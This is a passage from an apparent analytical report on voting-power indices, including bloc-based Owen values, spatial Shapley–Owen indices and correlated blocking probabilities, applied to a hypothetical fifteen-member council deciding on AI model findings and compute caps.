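How members are partitioned into blocs probably matters most. On Russia's AI resolution in November 2026, the six Western members of the Security Council were the likely opponents. If those six form one bloc, China and Russia form another, and the remaining seven are independents, the shares at quota 10 are 43/72 (60%) for the Western bloc, 7/72 (10%) for China and Russia, and 4.4% for each of the others. On the military AI resolution, by contrast, only Russia voted with the United States. An analyst who concluded from that vote that neither the United States nor any other member has a bloc would give the United States 1/15 (6.7%).

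A finding that threatened both powers' companies would again require a different partition. If the US and Chinese blocs of the 5–3–7 council merged to oppose a lower compute cap, their eight members would have 75% of the power at quota 10 and all of it at quota 8.

### More votes, less power

Most people would expect a voter with more votes to have at least as much power as a voter with fewer, a property called local monotonicity. The Shapley–Shubik index and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure both satisfy it, but their versions for blocs do not. Alonso-Meijide, Bowles and colleagues (2008) show this in *Monotonicity of power in games with a priori unions*, using the Catalan Parliament of 1995–1999, where five parties held 60, 34, 17, 13 and 11 of the 135 seats and a majority was 68.

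Without blocs, the largest party could form a majority with any other party, while the four smaller ones could outvote it only if all four voted together. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the largest party 6/10 of the power and each of the others 1/10. If the parties with 34, 13 and 11 seats form a bloc, there are three players, with 60, 58 and 17 seats. Any two of them have a majority, so each has a third of the power. The party with 17 seats keeps its whole third. The party with 34 seats has to share a third with two partners and ends up with a ninth, which is a third as much power as the party with half its seats.

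All three indices for blocs fail the test in this example. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, and say that passing would be a problem. Unlike a party that has stayed free, a party that has tied itself to two others can't bargain on its own behalf. That seems right if the bloc is real, but if the three parties merely tend to vote alike, the value of one ninth understates what the 34-seat party could do.

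A mild version of the failure appears on the fifteen-member council. At quota 8, a member of China's three-state bloc has an Owen value of 1/18 (5.6%), while an independent state, also with one vote, has 5/84 (6.0%). *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to using power indices to explain the outputs of AI systems, states that the Owen value violates symmetry, the principle that interchangeable voters have equal power. An analyst should therefore not treat a ranking of all fifteen states by Owen value as a ranking of diplomatic weight.

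Alonso-Meijide and colleagues propose two fairer tests. The first requires that, within a bloc, a member with more votes has at least as much power as a member with fewer. All three indices pass. The second applies the same requirement to whole blocs, and the Banzhaf–Owen value fails it. In the Catalan example, it gives the bloc with 58 seats a total of 3/8 and the party with 17 seats 4/8.

The Banzhaf–Owen value can rise when a bloc loses votes. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues construct a case with 22 votes and a quota of 17. A single voter has 6 votes and faces a bloc with 16, all held by one of its three members. Then one vote moves to the single voter, and the bloc's remaining 15 are split five to each member. Neither side can reach the quota alone in either case, but the bloc's total power rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The Owen value and the hybrid index don't have this problem, because in both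 a bloc's total depends only on the game between the blocs. That is a good reason to prefer either of them for comparing a US bloc with a Chinese one.

### Computing the value for larger bodies

A state in the US bloc faces eight other blocs and has four fellow members, so the formula covers 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 combinations. Because all votes are equal, an analyst can count them by size, as in the table of arrival places. The calculation is much harder for bodies with many members and unequal votes, since the number of combinations roughly doubles with each additional bloc. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the usual test case. Its members' votes depend on their financial contributions, and its 25 executive directors each represent a country or a group of countries. For any one director, the other 24 can divide in about 17 million ways.

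**Generating functions** count combinations by multiplying polynomials. Each bloc with w votes contributes a factor of 1 + xʷ, in which 1 stands for staying out and xʷ for joining. For the blocs outside the US bloc, the product is (1 + x³)(1 + x)⁷. The coefficient of x⁵ is 42, so the other blocs can combine to exactly five votes in 42 ways. The coefficients of x⁵ to x⁹ add up to 148, the number of divisions in which the US bloc is critical at quota 10. The Owen value requires a second variable to record the number of blocs in each combination, because the weights depend on that number. *Generating Functions for Coalitional Power Indices* (Bowles and Alonso-Meijide, 2005) applied the technique to the IMF.

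**The multilinear extension** is a polynomial that gives the probability of adoption if each voter i independently votes yes with probability xᵢ. Giménez and Puente turn it into a recipe for the Owen value, which they apply to the Madrid Assembly elected in 2015. Four parties had 48, 37, 27 and 17 of the 129 seats, with a majority of 65. The polynomial is

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃x₄ − x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₄ − x₁x₃x₄

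Suppose that the conservatives (party 1) and the liberals (party 4) form a bloc. The first step is to give all members of every other bloc the same variable and reduce its powers to 1, since a bloc votes only once. Here each of the other two parties is its own bloc, so nothing changes. The next step is to divide each term by the number of the bloc's own members in it, then by one plus the number of other blocs in it. The term x₁x₂ has one member and one other bloc, so its coefficient becomes 1/2. The term −x₁x₂x₄ has two members and one other bloc, so its coefficient becomes −1/4.

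A party's Owen value is the sum of the new coefficients of all terms that contain it. For the conservatives that is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 2/3, and for the liberals it is 1/3. Together they have exactly 65 seats and therefore all the power. Unlike the members of the US bloc, they don't share it equally, because the conservatives could also reach a majority with either of the other parties.

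Sampling is the fallback when exact methods take too long. *On stratified sampling for estimating coalitional values* (Saavedra-Nieves, 2022) sorts the combinations into groups by how many other blocs and how many fellow members they contain. For a state in the US bloc, that would make 9 × 5 = 45 groups. A program draws random combinations from each group and records how often the state is critical. The plain average of the 45 results estimates the Owen value, while an average weighted by group size estimates the Banzhaf–Owen value. Sorting first gives less random error than drawing from all combinations at once. The estimated Owen values may not add up to exactly 1, so the paper also gives a version that rescales them.

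### Recent extensions

The newest variant for blocs counts only the smallest winning coalitions. Dan Felsenthal proposed an index on this principle in 2016, reasoning that voters who share the rewards of winning want as few partners as possible. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) extends it to games whose players are already grouped into blocs. The resulting Felsenthal Owen index takes the winning coalitions with the fewest blocs, treats them as equally likely and divides the power in each equally among its blocs. It then repeats the procedure inside each bloc.

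One analysis examined the IMF as of March 2025, using a quota of 50%. When countries vote individually on the Board of Governors, the smallest winning coalition has nine members, and 77 of the 188 countries in the analysis have some power. When they vote in groups on the Executive Board, seven groups are enough to win, and only 38 countries have any power. The four countries with the most votes (the United States, Japan, China and Germany) each have nearly four times as much power on the Executive Board as France or Britain. Grouping helps some small members. Guatemala, for example, is 83rd by voting weight but among the ten most powerful countries on the Executive Board.

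The results for the 5–3–7 council are hard to believe. At quota 10, the winning coalitions with the fewest blocs consist of the US bloc, China's bloc and two independents. Each of the two large blocs gets 1/4, and each independent gets 1/14. At quota 8, the two large blocs can win alone, so they get half each and the seven independents get nothing. The index in effect predicts that Washington and Beijing will join forces because they can win with the fewest partners. That might make sense for parties forming a government, where fewer partners means more ministries for each, but a threshold finding gives the winners nothing to divide.

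Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2026), in *A coopetition index for coalitions in simple games*, measure a group's cohesion: whether its members need each other or could replace each other. For two voters i and j and a set T of others already in favour, they calculate

c = v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

where v is 1 if the coalition wins and 0 if it loses. The result is 1 if the two succeed only together, −1 if either of them would be enough alone, and 0 otherwise. The index averages this over the possible sets T. For a larger group, it also averages over the ways to split the group in two. Dividing the average by the probability that the group as a whole is critical gives a score from −1 (pure competition) to 1 (pure cooperation).

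Aleandri and Dall'Aglio developed it partly because another test, whether a group's power rises when it merges, can mislead. In one of their five-voter examples, two voters raise their combined Shapley–Shubik power by 1/6 when they merge. Yet whenever the weaker one could make a losing coalition win by joining it, the stronger one could do the same without the weaker one's help, so the two are closer to rivals than to partners.

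If the fifteen-member council has no blocs and thirteen states vote by coin toss, the score for the other two is 0 at quota 8, because situations in which both are needed are as common as those in which either one is enough. At quota 10, their score for adopting a finding is 2/7, because both are needed in 1,287 situations and either one is enough in 715. For blocking, the two counts swap and the score is −2/7. A high quota makes supporters depend on each other more and makes objectors easier to replace, so a leader who loses one ally may find a substitute among the independents more easily than the finding's sponsors could.

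The score depends only on the voting rule, not on whether two governments agree. Two states with identical voting records would get the same score of 2/7 as two that have never voted together.

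## Placing states on a political map: the Shapley–Owen spatial index

The Owen value requires a list of blocs, and moving one state into or out of a bloc can change the result a great deal. The Shapley–Owen spatial index replaces the list with each state's political position, or ideal point, which an analyst can estimate from UN votes. These positions determine which states would join a yes camp early and which would join late.

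Guillermo Owen proposed the idea in 1971 and applied it to the eleven parties of the Israeli parliament formed in 1965, according to Soh Voutsa (2020), in *Deegan-Packel & Johnston spatial power indices and characterizations*. Lloyd Shapley gave it the form that most researchers now use in *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization* (1977). The calculation has four steps:

1. Place every state's ideal point on a map with one or more dimensions.
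2. Treat each finding as a direction across the map. The state furthest along in that direction likes the finding most and joins the yes camp first, and the others follow in order.
3. Find the pivot, which is the state whose vote completes the quota.
4. Repeat for every direction. A state's index is the share of directions in which it is the pivot.

The Shapley–Shubik index counts every order in which the states could join a coalition. The spatial index counts only the orders that follow some direction across the political map, so close allies usually join one after the other and rivals rarely do.

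### Fifteen states on a line

When states are placed on a line, support for a finding can build in only two directions. If the council's members are numbered from 1 to 15, with the United States at 1 and China at 15, a finding against a Chinese model would gather support from state 1 upwards, and a finding against an American model from state 15 downwards.

At quota 8, the eighth state to join is state 8 in both directions, so it has all the power. At quota 10, the tenth to join is state 10 in one direction and state 6 in the other. If both directions are equally likely, each of those two states has half the power and the other thirteen have none. At quota q, the pivotal states are q and 16 − q, so a state at the end of the line has power only if the quota requires unanimity.

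Both leaders therefore score zero at either quota, whereas the Owen value gave the United States and its allies equal shares of the largest bloc's power. Despite its zero score, the United States can block a finding against an American model at quota 10 if states 2 to 6 also refuse. The outcome depends on state 6, because it is the least reluctant of the six, and if it refuses, the others almost certainly will too.

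However, this zero can depend on differences between allies that are too small for any estimate to detect. If states 1 to 6 have exactly the same ideal point, the usual convention divides their joint half equally, so the United States rises from zero to 1/12 (8.3%) and state 6 falls from 50% to the same share.

A line best suits changes to a numerical threshold. Suppose each of 15 states has a preferred compute cap, and the states are numbered from the loosest preference to the strictest. At quota 10, no proposal can replace a cap that lies between the preferences of states 6 and 10, the two pivots. States 1 to 6 would refuse anything stricter, states 10 to 15 would refuse anything looser, and either group is large enough to block. At quota 8, the range shrinks to the preference of state 8. Godfrey's *Computation of the Shapley-Owen Power Index in Two Dimensions* makes the same point about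 supermajority rules in general: a decision against the status quo becomes possible only once events have pushed the status quo outside the range between the two pivots. An alarming test result might do that by changing which caps governments prefer.

### Three states in a plane

Two dimensions allow many more orders. If one state is at the point (2, 1) and another is at (1, 3), the first is ahead by 2 to 1 on a finding that points due east, and the second is ahead by 3 to 1 on one that points due north. They change places when the finding points about 27° anticlockwise from due east, at right angles to the line between the two states.

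Position of state i in direction θ = xᵢ cos θ + yᵢ sin θ

Each pair of states changes places twice in a full turn. Three states form three pairs, so the turn has six sectors, each with its own order. Under majority rule, the pivot is the state that joins second, with one of the others ahead of it and the other behind. The directions that put a state second span a total of twice the angle at its corner of the triangle.

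Index under majority rule = (angle at the state's corner) ÷ 180°

For example, if the angles are 120°, 30° and 30°, the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The state at the 120° corner has most of the power because it lies roughly between the other two. If it moves onto the line between them, its angle grows to 180° and it has all the power, like state 8 on the line.

If all three must agree, the pivot is the state that joins last, and the formula becomes (180° − angle) ÷ 360°. The same three states then get 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. As on the line, a stricter quota moves power from states in the middle to states at the edge.

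In a well-known application of the index, *The Distribution of Power in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Frank and Shapley, 1981) used votes from the 1977–78 term to place the nine justices in three dimensions. It found that although the justices had equal votes, Justice Powell's position near the centre would make him pivotal in about 35% of decisions, compared with 11% for each justice if power were split equally.

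The index can also be used to find a compromise position. In *Optimal location of candidates in ideological space*, Owen and Shapley (1989) showed that, under very general conditions, the average of the voters' ideal points, weighted by their indices, is the position that rivals are least likely to defeat. For the three states above, that position is a third of the way from the state at the wide corner to the midpoint between the other two. The result requires a two-dimensional map and a voting rule under which one side can win in any two-way split. The council meets the second condition at quota 8 but not at quota 10, where a 9–6 split leaves neither side able to adopt anything.

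### Why directions are enough

Owen's 1971 version treated an issue as a point on the map, and voters joined in order of their distance from it. Ono and Muto (1997), in *Party Power in the House of Councilors in Japan*, explain why Shapley changed this. Owen's calculation of power from angles requires one dimension fewer than the number of voters, which would mean a fourteen-dimensional map for this council, whereas Shapley's directions work in any number of dimensions.

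Martin, Nganmeni and Tchantcho (2017) showed in *The Owen and Shapley spatial power indices* that ordering voters by distance gives the same index as Shapley's method if an issue can be any point in the space. The case of three voters on a line shows why. If the issue lies between the outer two, the middle voter may be the closest and join first. But almost all of the infinite line lies beyond them, and from there the voters join in order from one end to the other, exactly as they would for a direction.

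One weakness is that the result relies on most issues being far from every voter, but a compute cap of 10²³ instead of 10²⁴ FLOP may well be close to what several governments want.

### Findings do not come from all directions

The index assumes that an issue is equally likely to point in any direction on the map. This is hard to defend for threshold findings, because a finding's subject largely determines the order in which states support it, from most to least willing. A finding against an American model and one against a Chinese model would produce opposite orders. A lower compute cap that binds both countries' companies would make the United States and China the two least willing supporters.

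On the line, if four in five findings concern American models, the correction changes the split of power at quota 10 from half each to 80% for state 6 and 20% for state 10. At quota 8, state 8 keeps all the power because it is the pivot in both directions.

The lower cap needs a second dimension. Suppose the map's horizontal axis runs from alignment with the United States to alignment with China, and the vertical axis measures support for strict limits. The earlier council has five members in the US bloc, three in China's bloc and seven independents. Each group shares one ideal point, and the independents' point is higher because they have no frontier AI companies to protect. Suppose the three points form a triangle with an angle of 120° at the independents' point and 30° at each of the others.

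At quota 8, any two of the groups can adopt a finding, so the formula for three states applies unchanged. At quota 10, the two blocs can't reach the quota without the independents, so a bloc is pivotal only when it joins second, after the independents.

| Findings | US bloc | China's bloc | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely, quota 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| All directions equally likely, quota 10 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/6 |
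| Only findings against one side's model, either quota | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only lower caps that both blocs oppose, either quota | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The independents' share ranges from 100% to zero depending on the type of finding, even though every state keeps the same position and the same number of votes. Findings against one side's model point roughly along the horizontal axis, so one bloc joins first, the other joins last, and the independents decide. For a lower cap, the independents join first and the less hostile bloc decides. (The last row assumes that each bloc is equally likely to be the less hostile one.) If eight in ten findings concerned particular models and the other two were lower caps of this kind, the independents would have 80% and each bloc 10%.

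The shape of the triangle also matters. If the US bloc were at the 120° corner and all directions were equally likely, its share at quota 10 would be 1/3 instead of 1/12. With the same 5–3–7 split, the Owen value gives the US bloc 43%, because in that calculation the independents have no tendency to join between the two blocs.

### What happened when researchers used real agendas

Ono and Muto encountered the same problem with actual votes. They studied the upper house of Japan's parliament from 1989 to 1992, when the governing Liberal Democrats had lost their majority but were still the largest party. Six parties held 240 seats, including 109 held by the Liberal Democrats, and a bill needed 127 votes. They estimated the parties' positions from 133 divided votes.

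With two dimensions and all directions equally likely, the Liberal Democrats had an index of 0.155, while the Democratic Socialists, with 10 seats, had 0.458. Ono and Muto thought nobody would accept this result. The cabinet submitted most of the bills, and 85 of the 133 pointed in the same direction, with every party except the Communists in favour. When Ono and Muto replaced the full circle of directions with the directions of the 133 actual votes, the Liberal Democrats' index rose to 0.639.

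They judged the new figures partly by how well they matched the usual view of Japanese politics. That is a weak test, but a simple check supports the figures. On those 85 bills, the Liberal Democrats were the only party that could have changed the outcome alone. The yes camp had 226 seats, and would have had 117 without the Liberal Democrats but still 152 without the next largest party.

The number of dimensions also affected the results. On a single left–right line, the Liberal Democrats had no power, even when Ono and Muto used the actual votes. With five dimensions, their index was 0.511. An analyst who puts states on a map should therefore report the index for at least two different numbers of dimensions.

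Ono and Muto describe other ways researchers have corrected for skewed agendas. In their study of the Supreme Court, Frank and Shapley transformed the map until the observed cases were spread evenly around the circle, and moved the justices' positions to match. A 1986 study of US presidential elections found that every election since 1964 fell within a sector of about 90°, and treated only the directions in that sector as equally likely.

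None of these methods has enough data for threshold findings, because none of the UN's votes on AI concerned a particular model. The mix of findings therefore has to be assumed, and stating that assumption openly is better than averaging over a full circle of directions.

### Weighting the directions and adding chance

An analyst can include such an assumption in the index by giving each direction its own probability. A state's index is then the total probability of the directions in which it is pivotal. Albizuri and Goikoetxea (2022), in *Probabilistic Owen-Shapley spatial power indices*, identify the formal properties that define this family of indices.

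The probabilities could come from knowledge of who writes the proposals. Barr and Passarelli took this approach in a 2009 study of the Council of the European Union, where only the European Commission can make proposals on most issues. They assumed that the Commission's preferences fix the content of each proposal and that governments are uncertain only about those preferences, according to Benati and Vittucci Marzetti's *Probabilistic spatial power indexes* (2011). The probability of each direction then follows from what governments expect the Commission to prefer.

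This fits the draft ISIA treaty quite well, since its Technical Secretariat proposes new thresholds through the Director-General. If the Secretariat only proposes tightening, we can remove every direction with a downward component from the map above. If the remaining directions are equally likely, each bloc's share at quota 10 doubles from 1/12 to 1/6. The independents lose power because they would have been pivotal on the findings they like least, which are among those removed.

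Benati and Vittucci Marzetti also repeated two of Passarelli and Barr's criticisms of the spatial index: it concentrates power among very few voters, and small changes in position can have large effects on it. Fifteen states on a plane have 105 pairs, so a full turn produces at most 210 of the roughly 1.3 trillion possible orders, and the rest have no chance of occurring.

Their remedy is to add chance to each state's enthusiasm:

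Support of state i for a finding = (support predicted from its ideal point) + random noise

The noise covers whatever the map leaves out, such as a change of government or a trade dispute. If the noise is negligible, the result is the ordinary spatial index. If the predicted support is the same for every state, only the noise distinguishes them, and the result is the Shapley–Shubik index.

Suppose three states on a line decide by majority rule, with noise such that, at each step, a state is twice as likely to join next as its neighbour one place further from the supportive end. The odds of joining first are then 4 : 2 : 1. The middle state is pivotal when it joins second, either after the state nearest the supportive end (4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21) or after the furthest one (1/7 × 1/3 = 1/21). Its index is therefore 9/21, or 43%, compared with 100% without noise and 33% when the order is entirely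 random. If support is equally likely to start from either end, the two end states get 29% each.

The same change would give a leader at the end of the fifteen-state line some power, because it would occasionally be the eighth state to join at quota 8, or the tenth at quota 10. How much power it gains depends on the amount of noise, which an analyst would have to estimate from how often governments depart from their usual positions.

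### Computing the index

Godfrey's method is easy to program. The computer draws a line through the map, marks where each ideal point falls on it, and records which voter is pivotal. It then turns the line by a small angle and repeats. After half a turn, the number of times each voter was pivotal, divided by the number of steps, approximates that voter's index. At a quota such as 10, every line has two pivots, one for each direction, so the program has to count both.

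The method needs only a small change when voters have unequal votes, because the pivot is whoever brings the total up to the quota. In one of Godfrey's tests, two voters at the same point got 0.37 each, and a single voter with two votes in their place got essentially their combined total. He couldn't settle how to divide power between voters who share a point but have different numbers of votes. The method also extends to more dimensions, where the line turns through more than one angle. *The Owen–Shapley Spatial Power Index in Three-Dimensional Space* (2021) covers three dimensions. *Applications of Shapley-Owen Values and the Spatial Copeland Winner* (Godfrey, Grofman and Feld, 2011) describes an algorithm that can handle bodies as large as the US House of Representatives.

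Godfrey tried his method on the IMF's Executive Board, with one axis for free trade and one for easy money. The positions were partly guesses, so the results only illustrate how the index behaves. The United States had 17% of the votes but a low index, because it was far from most other members. When Godfrey moved the United States to the position hardest to defeat, it had nearly all the power. Cutting its votes to 12.5% with all members in their original positions left its index unchanged.

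He found the opposite for the UN Security Council. To represent the veto, he gave each permanent member seven votes, each elected member one, and set the quota at 39. If one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes. Most of the power then went to permanent members at the edge of the map, and Britain nearly doubled its index by moving into a corner. Without vetoes, as in the draft ISIA treaty, an extreme position would give a leader much less power.

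A little evidence suggests that the index identifies voters who matter in practice. Godfrey compared it with records of which members of Congress were targeted by interest groups over President Clinton's 1993 health bill. In three committees, the correlation between a member's index and the number of groups targeting that member was 0.23, 0.54 and 0.51. The index was sometimes far off. The most heavily targeted member of one committee had an index of zero, and the groups ignored a senator with the second-highest index on his committee because he wasn't up for re-election. On the fifteen-state council, lobbyists using the index would similarly target states 6 and 10, but the index doesn't measure whether those governments are open to persuasion.

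### Luck or power?

Some theorists reject any power index that uses preferences. Their main target was a 1999 proposal by Steunenberg and colleagues, who measured a player's power by how close outcomes tend to be to its ideal point. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler replied in 2005 that a preference-based index makes no theoretical sense. They see power as an ability to affect outcomes, which a voter has whether or not it wants to use it. A state could get what it wants through luck, without having that ability.

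Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén agreed about luck but not about preferences. Their example in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player* (2002) has seven voters, A to G, in order along a line, with five votes needed. The status quo is to the left of A, and someone proposes a point between E and F, slightly closer to E. If the proposal passes, E is the voter closest to the outcome, but only by luck, because E would have accepted it anyway, as would D, F and G. C has the power because the fifth vote has to come from C, who accepts only if the proposal is closer to C's ideal point than the status quo is.

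According to Benati and Vittucci Marzetti, Napel and Widgrén answered Braham and Holler by defining power as how sensitive the outcome is to a player's actions or preferences. Moving C's ideal point slightly could decide whether the proposal passes, while moving E's would change nothing. To measure power before anyone knows the preferences, Widgrén and Napel average this sensitivity over all the preferences the players might have.

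The Shapley–Owen index fits their side of the dispute, since it rewards being pivotal rather than being close to the result. The disagreement still matters for the council. Suppose a finding against an American model fails at quota 10 by nine votes to six, with states 1 to 6 refusing. Under the voting rule alone, all six are critical, because any one of them could have carried the finding by voting yes. A theorist who ignores preferences would credit the United States and state 6 equally for the result. On the map, only state 6 counts, because nobody expects the United States to vote against its own developer.

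Braham and Holler's position suits drafting a voting rule, for the same reason a priori measures do. Someone trying to get this particular finding adopted would learn more from the map, which shows that state 6 is the one to persuade.

But the map treats each state's ideal point as independent of other states, though American influence may explain state 6's position. If a shift in the American position would move state 6 too, the United States has power over the outcome by Napel and Widgrén's test. The votes of 2025, when the United States changed its position and most of its allies did not, suggest that this influence is often weak. Where it exists, ideal points estimated from past votes already reflect it, and the index attributes its effects to state 6.

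## Estimating blocking probability when votes are correlated

A treaty drafter will probably want to know how likely a finding is to fail if the United States or China opposes it, whatever explains each state's position. Estimating that probability requires a model in which one state's vote can depend on another's.

### A probability for every division

Instead of treating all divisions as equally likely, an analyst can give them any probabilities that add up to 1, the general case in Machover's discussion note. Two quantities then matter for this council:

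Probability that state i is critical = total probability of the divisions in which exactly q − 1 of the other fourteen states vote yes

Blocking probability of state i = P(i votes no and the finding fails) ÷ P(i votes no)

The probability that a state's vote changes the outcome equals the Penrose–Banzhaf measure when every state votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. The conditional blocking probability is a forecast of how likely a finding is to be blocked once a state has decided to oppose it.

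Suppose instead that every state votes yes independently with probability 0.8, roughly the General Assembly's average for 2024 if abstentions count as refusals. At quota 10, a finding that the United States opposes needs ten yes votes from the other fourteen states and fails 13.0% of the time. If the United States supports the finding, it fails 4.4% of the time. The difference, 8.6 percentage points, equals the probability that the United States is critical. The same is true of any voter who votes independently, which is a good reason to use the probability of being critical as a measure of influence in that case.

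The 13.0% depends heavily on the yes rate of the other states, as these blocking probabilities at quota 10 show:

| Yes rate of the other states | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One opponent | 91.0% | 52.4% | 13.0% | 0.9% |
| Five united opponents | 99.9% | 98.3% | 89.3% | 65.1% |

If states vote by coin toss, the result is rarely close under a two-thirds rule. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the yes rate equal to the quota, which makes close votes as common as possible. On the council that means a yes rate of 2/3, and each state would be critical 21.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% under coin tosses.

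This yes rate comes from work on a problem with voting weights in Ontario County, New York. Under a three-quarters rule, the weights that best matched Penrose–Banzhaf power to population gave the town of Victor 26.5% of the votes, although it has only 14.1% of the people. Victor's share of the votes was enough for a veto, which the power figures did not show. The yes rate is useful for comparing voting rules, but it doesn't forecast how states will vote, so the rest of this section uses 0.8 instead.

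### United blocs

If several states always refuse together, the method of calculation barely changes. With four opponents and a quota of 10, at least ten of the other eleven states must vote yes. All eleven vote yes 8.6% of the time and exactly ten do 23.6% of the time, so the finding passes 32.2% of the time and fails 67.8%.

| United opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
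| Findings blocked, quota 10 | 13.0% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 67.8% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Findings blocked, quota 8 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 16.1% | 32.2% | 56.4% | 83.2% | 100% |

A bloc can be effective well before it has a guaranteed veto. At quota 10, four opponents block two findings in three, because they need only two of the other eleven states to refuse for their own reasons. The fourth opponent raises the blocking probability by about 24 percentage points, more than any other. The sixth guarantees a block but adds only 11 points, because a five-member bloc fails only if all ten other states vote yes.

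A simple majority (quota 8) is much harder to block than quota 10. Six opponents have a veto at quota 10 but block only 56% of findings at quota 8. A leader with two allies blocks 44% of findings at quota 10 and 7% at quota 8. A drafter worried about blocs would therefore gain a lot from the lower quota, at least while most unaligned states tend to vote yes.

### Allies who sometimes break away

Like the Owen value, the table assumes perfect discipline within a bloc. A follow rate below 1 relaxes that assumption. Suppose the leader opposes a finding and has five allies, each of which votes like everyone else when it doesn't copy the leader.

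Chance that an ally refuses = f + (1 − f) × 0.2

Here f is the follow rate, and 0.2 is the chance that an ally would have refused anyway.

| Follow rate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each ally refuses | 20% | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| Findings blocked, quota 10 | 13.0% | 56.4% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Findings blocked, quota 8 | 1.2% | 14.6% | 45.1% | 56.4% |

At a follow rate of 0.9, all five allies refuse only 66% of the time, but the leader still blocks 94% of findings at quota 10. When an ally does not refuse, one of the nine unaligned states often does. The leader therefore blocks slightly more findings with five allies at this follow rate than with four perfectly loyal ones, with whom it would block 89%.

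Zwillinger (2013), in *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, similarly extended the Penrose–Banzhaf measure to teams that are only partly united. He asked, among other things, how much more united the Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have had to be to match the Democrats' power over cloture, the vote that ends a debate.

An ally's follow rate is lower than the share of votes on which it matches the leader, because it would have voted the same way on some of them anyway. If an ally refuses 60% of the findings the leader opposes but would have refused 20% without the leader's influence, its follow rate is 50%. Over Guatemala, three in seven American allies (43%) voted no with Washington. If each would have refused 20% of the time without American influence, the follow rate was 29%.

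The table also assumes that each ally decides separately. If all five instead copy the leader on the same half of the findings and ignore it on the other half, its blocking probability barely changes at quota 10 (56.5% instead of 56.4%) but nearly doubles at quota 8, from 14.6% to 28.8%. At quota 8, a simple majority, the leader needs seven other refusals to block a finding, and it is much more likely to get them if its allies all copy it together.

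### Estimating the probabilities from past votes

The most direct method is to take every past vote on which the United States refused and record how often at least six of the fifteen states refused. That share estimates the blocking probability at quota 10 without any model of who follows whom.

The sample will be small, because the United States voted no on about 50 Assembly resolutions in 2024. If 60% of them would have failed on the council, the margin of error would be about 14 points, even if the votes were independent. Adding earlier years would enlarge the sample but include votes cast under previous governments and alliances.

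There is too little data to estimate a separate probability for every division. Ten years at 95 votes a year would give 950 observations for 32,768 possible divisions, so at least 97% of the divisions would never appear, and a simple count would put the probability of each at zero. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the US Supreme Court, where nine justices can divide in only 512 ways. Kaniovski and Leech (2007), in *A Behavioural Power Index*, found only 32% of those divisions in 1,110 cases decided by the same nine justices.

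A correlation model needs far fewer numbers. For the council, it needs a yes rate for each state and a correlation coefficient for each pair of states, or 15 + 105 = 120 numbers. The coefficient corrects for chance agreement, much as κ and π do.

P(both vote yes) = pᵢpⱼ + cᵢⱼ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

If two states each vote yes on 80% of findings and voted independently, they would both vote yes on 64%. If they both vote yes on 70%, the correlation between their votes is (0.70 − 0.64)/(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.375.

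A model must then turn the pairs into probabilities for whole divisions. The statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur wrote the probability of a division as the probability it would have if the votes were independent, multiplied by a correction for each pair, each group of three, and so on. Analysts usually keep only the pairs:

Probability of a division = (probability if votes were independent) × (1 + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

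The sum runs over all pairs of states, and z measures how unusual a vote is for the state casting it. For a state with a yes rate of 0.8, z is 0.5 for a yes and −2 for a no. Two such states add 4 times their correlation to the sum if both vote no, and subtract their correlation if they split. *A note on the probability of at least k successes* (Zaigraev and Kaniovski, 2012) uses this shortened version to calculate the chance that enough correlated voters say yes to meet a quota.

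Suppose the United States has no allies and opposes a finding, while the other fourteen states each have a yes rate of 0.8 and a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The correlation raises the blocking probability from 13.0% to 28.0% at quota 10, and from 1.2% to 6.6% at quota 8. A small correlation between states outside the bloc can double a lone opponent's chance of blocking a finding, because those states' refusals come in clusters.

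With these yes rates, however, the shortened model gives some divisions a negative probability once the correlation exceeds 0.138. This limit is a serious problem for UN data because, with 95 votes, random error alone typically shifts an estimated correlation by about 0.1. Among the council's 105 pairs of states, about five would look significantly correlated at the usual 5% level even if all states voted independently.

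Pairwise correlations also leave out information. In the slides *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent*, Kaniovski warns that zero correlation doesn't generally imply independence, and that two states can each be positively correlated with a third but not with each other. He suggests calculating the lowest and highest power across all sets of probabilities consistent with the data. For the council, such a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single blocking probability.

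Estimating a follow rate takes the least data, but a few votes still aren't enough. In 2025, Israel withheld a yes vote on five of the six paragraphs on military AI that the United States opposed. If those votes were six independent tests, the 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to almost 100% for Israel's refusal rate, and from about 0.2 to 0.99 for its follow rate. At quota 10, a leader with five such allies would block between 28% and nearly all of the findings. That range is too narrow because the six votes concerned a single resolution and so can't be treated as independent.

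### How far off the standard measures are

Correlation affects the Penrose–Banzhaf measure too. In *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (2007; journal version 2008), Kaniovski calculated the measure's error for one independent voter facing others whose votes are correlated. Many sets of probabilities can fit the same yes rates and correlations, so he picks the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from independent voting.

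For a simple majority with an odd number of voters n, yes rates of one half and the same correlation c between all the others, the result is simple:

Actual probability of being critical = Penrose–Banzhaf measure × (1 − c(n − 1)/2)

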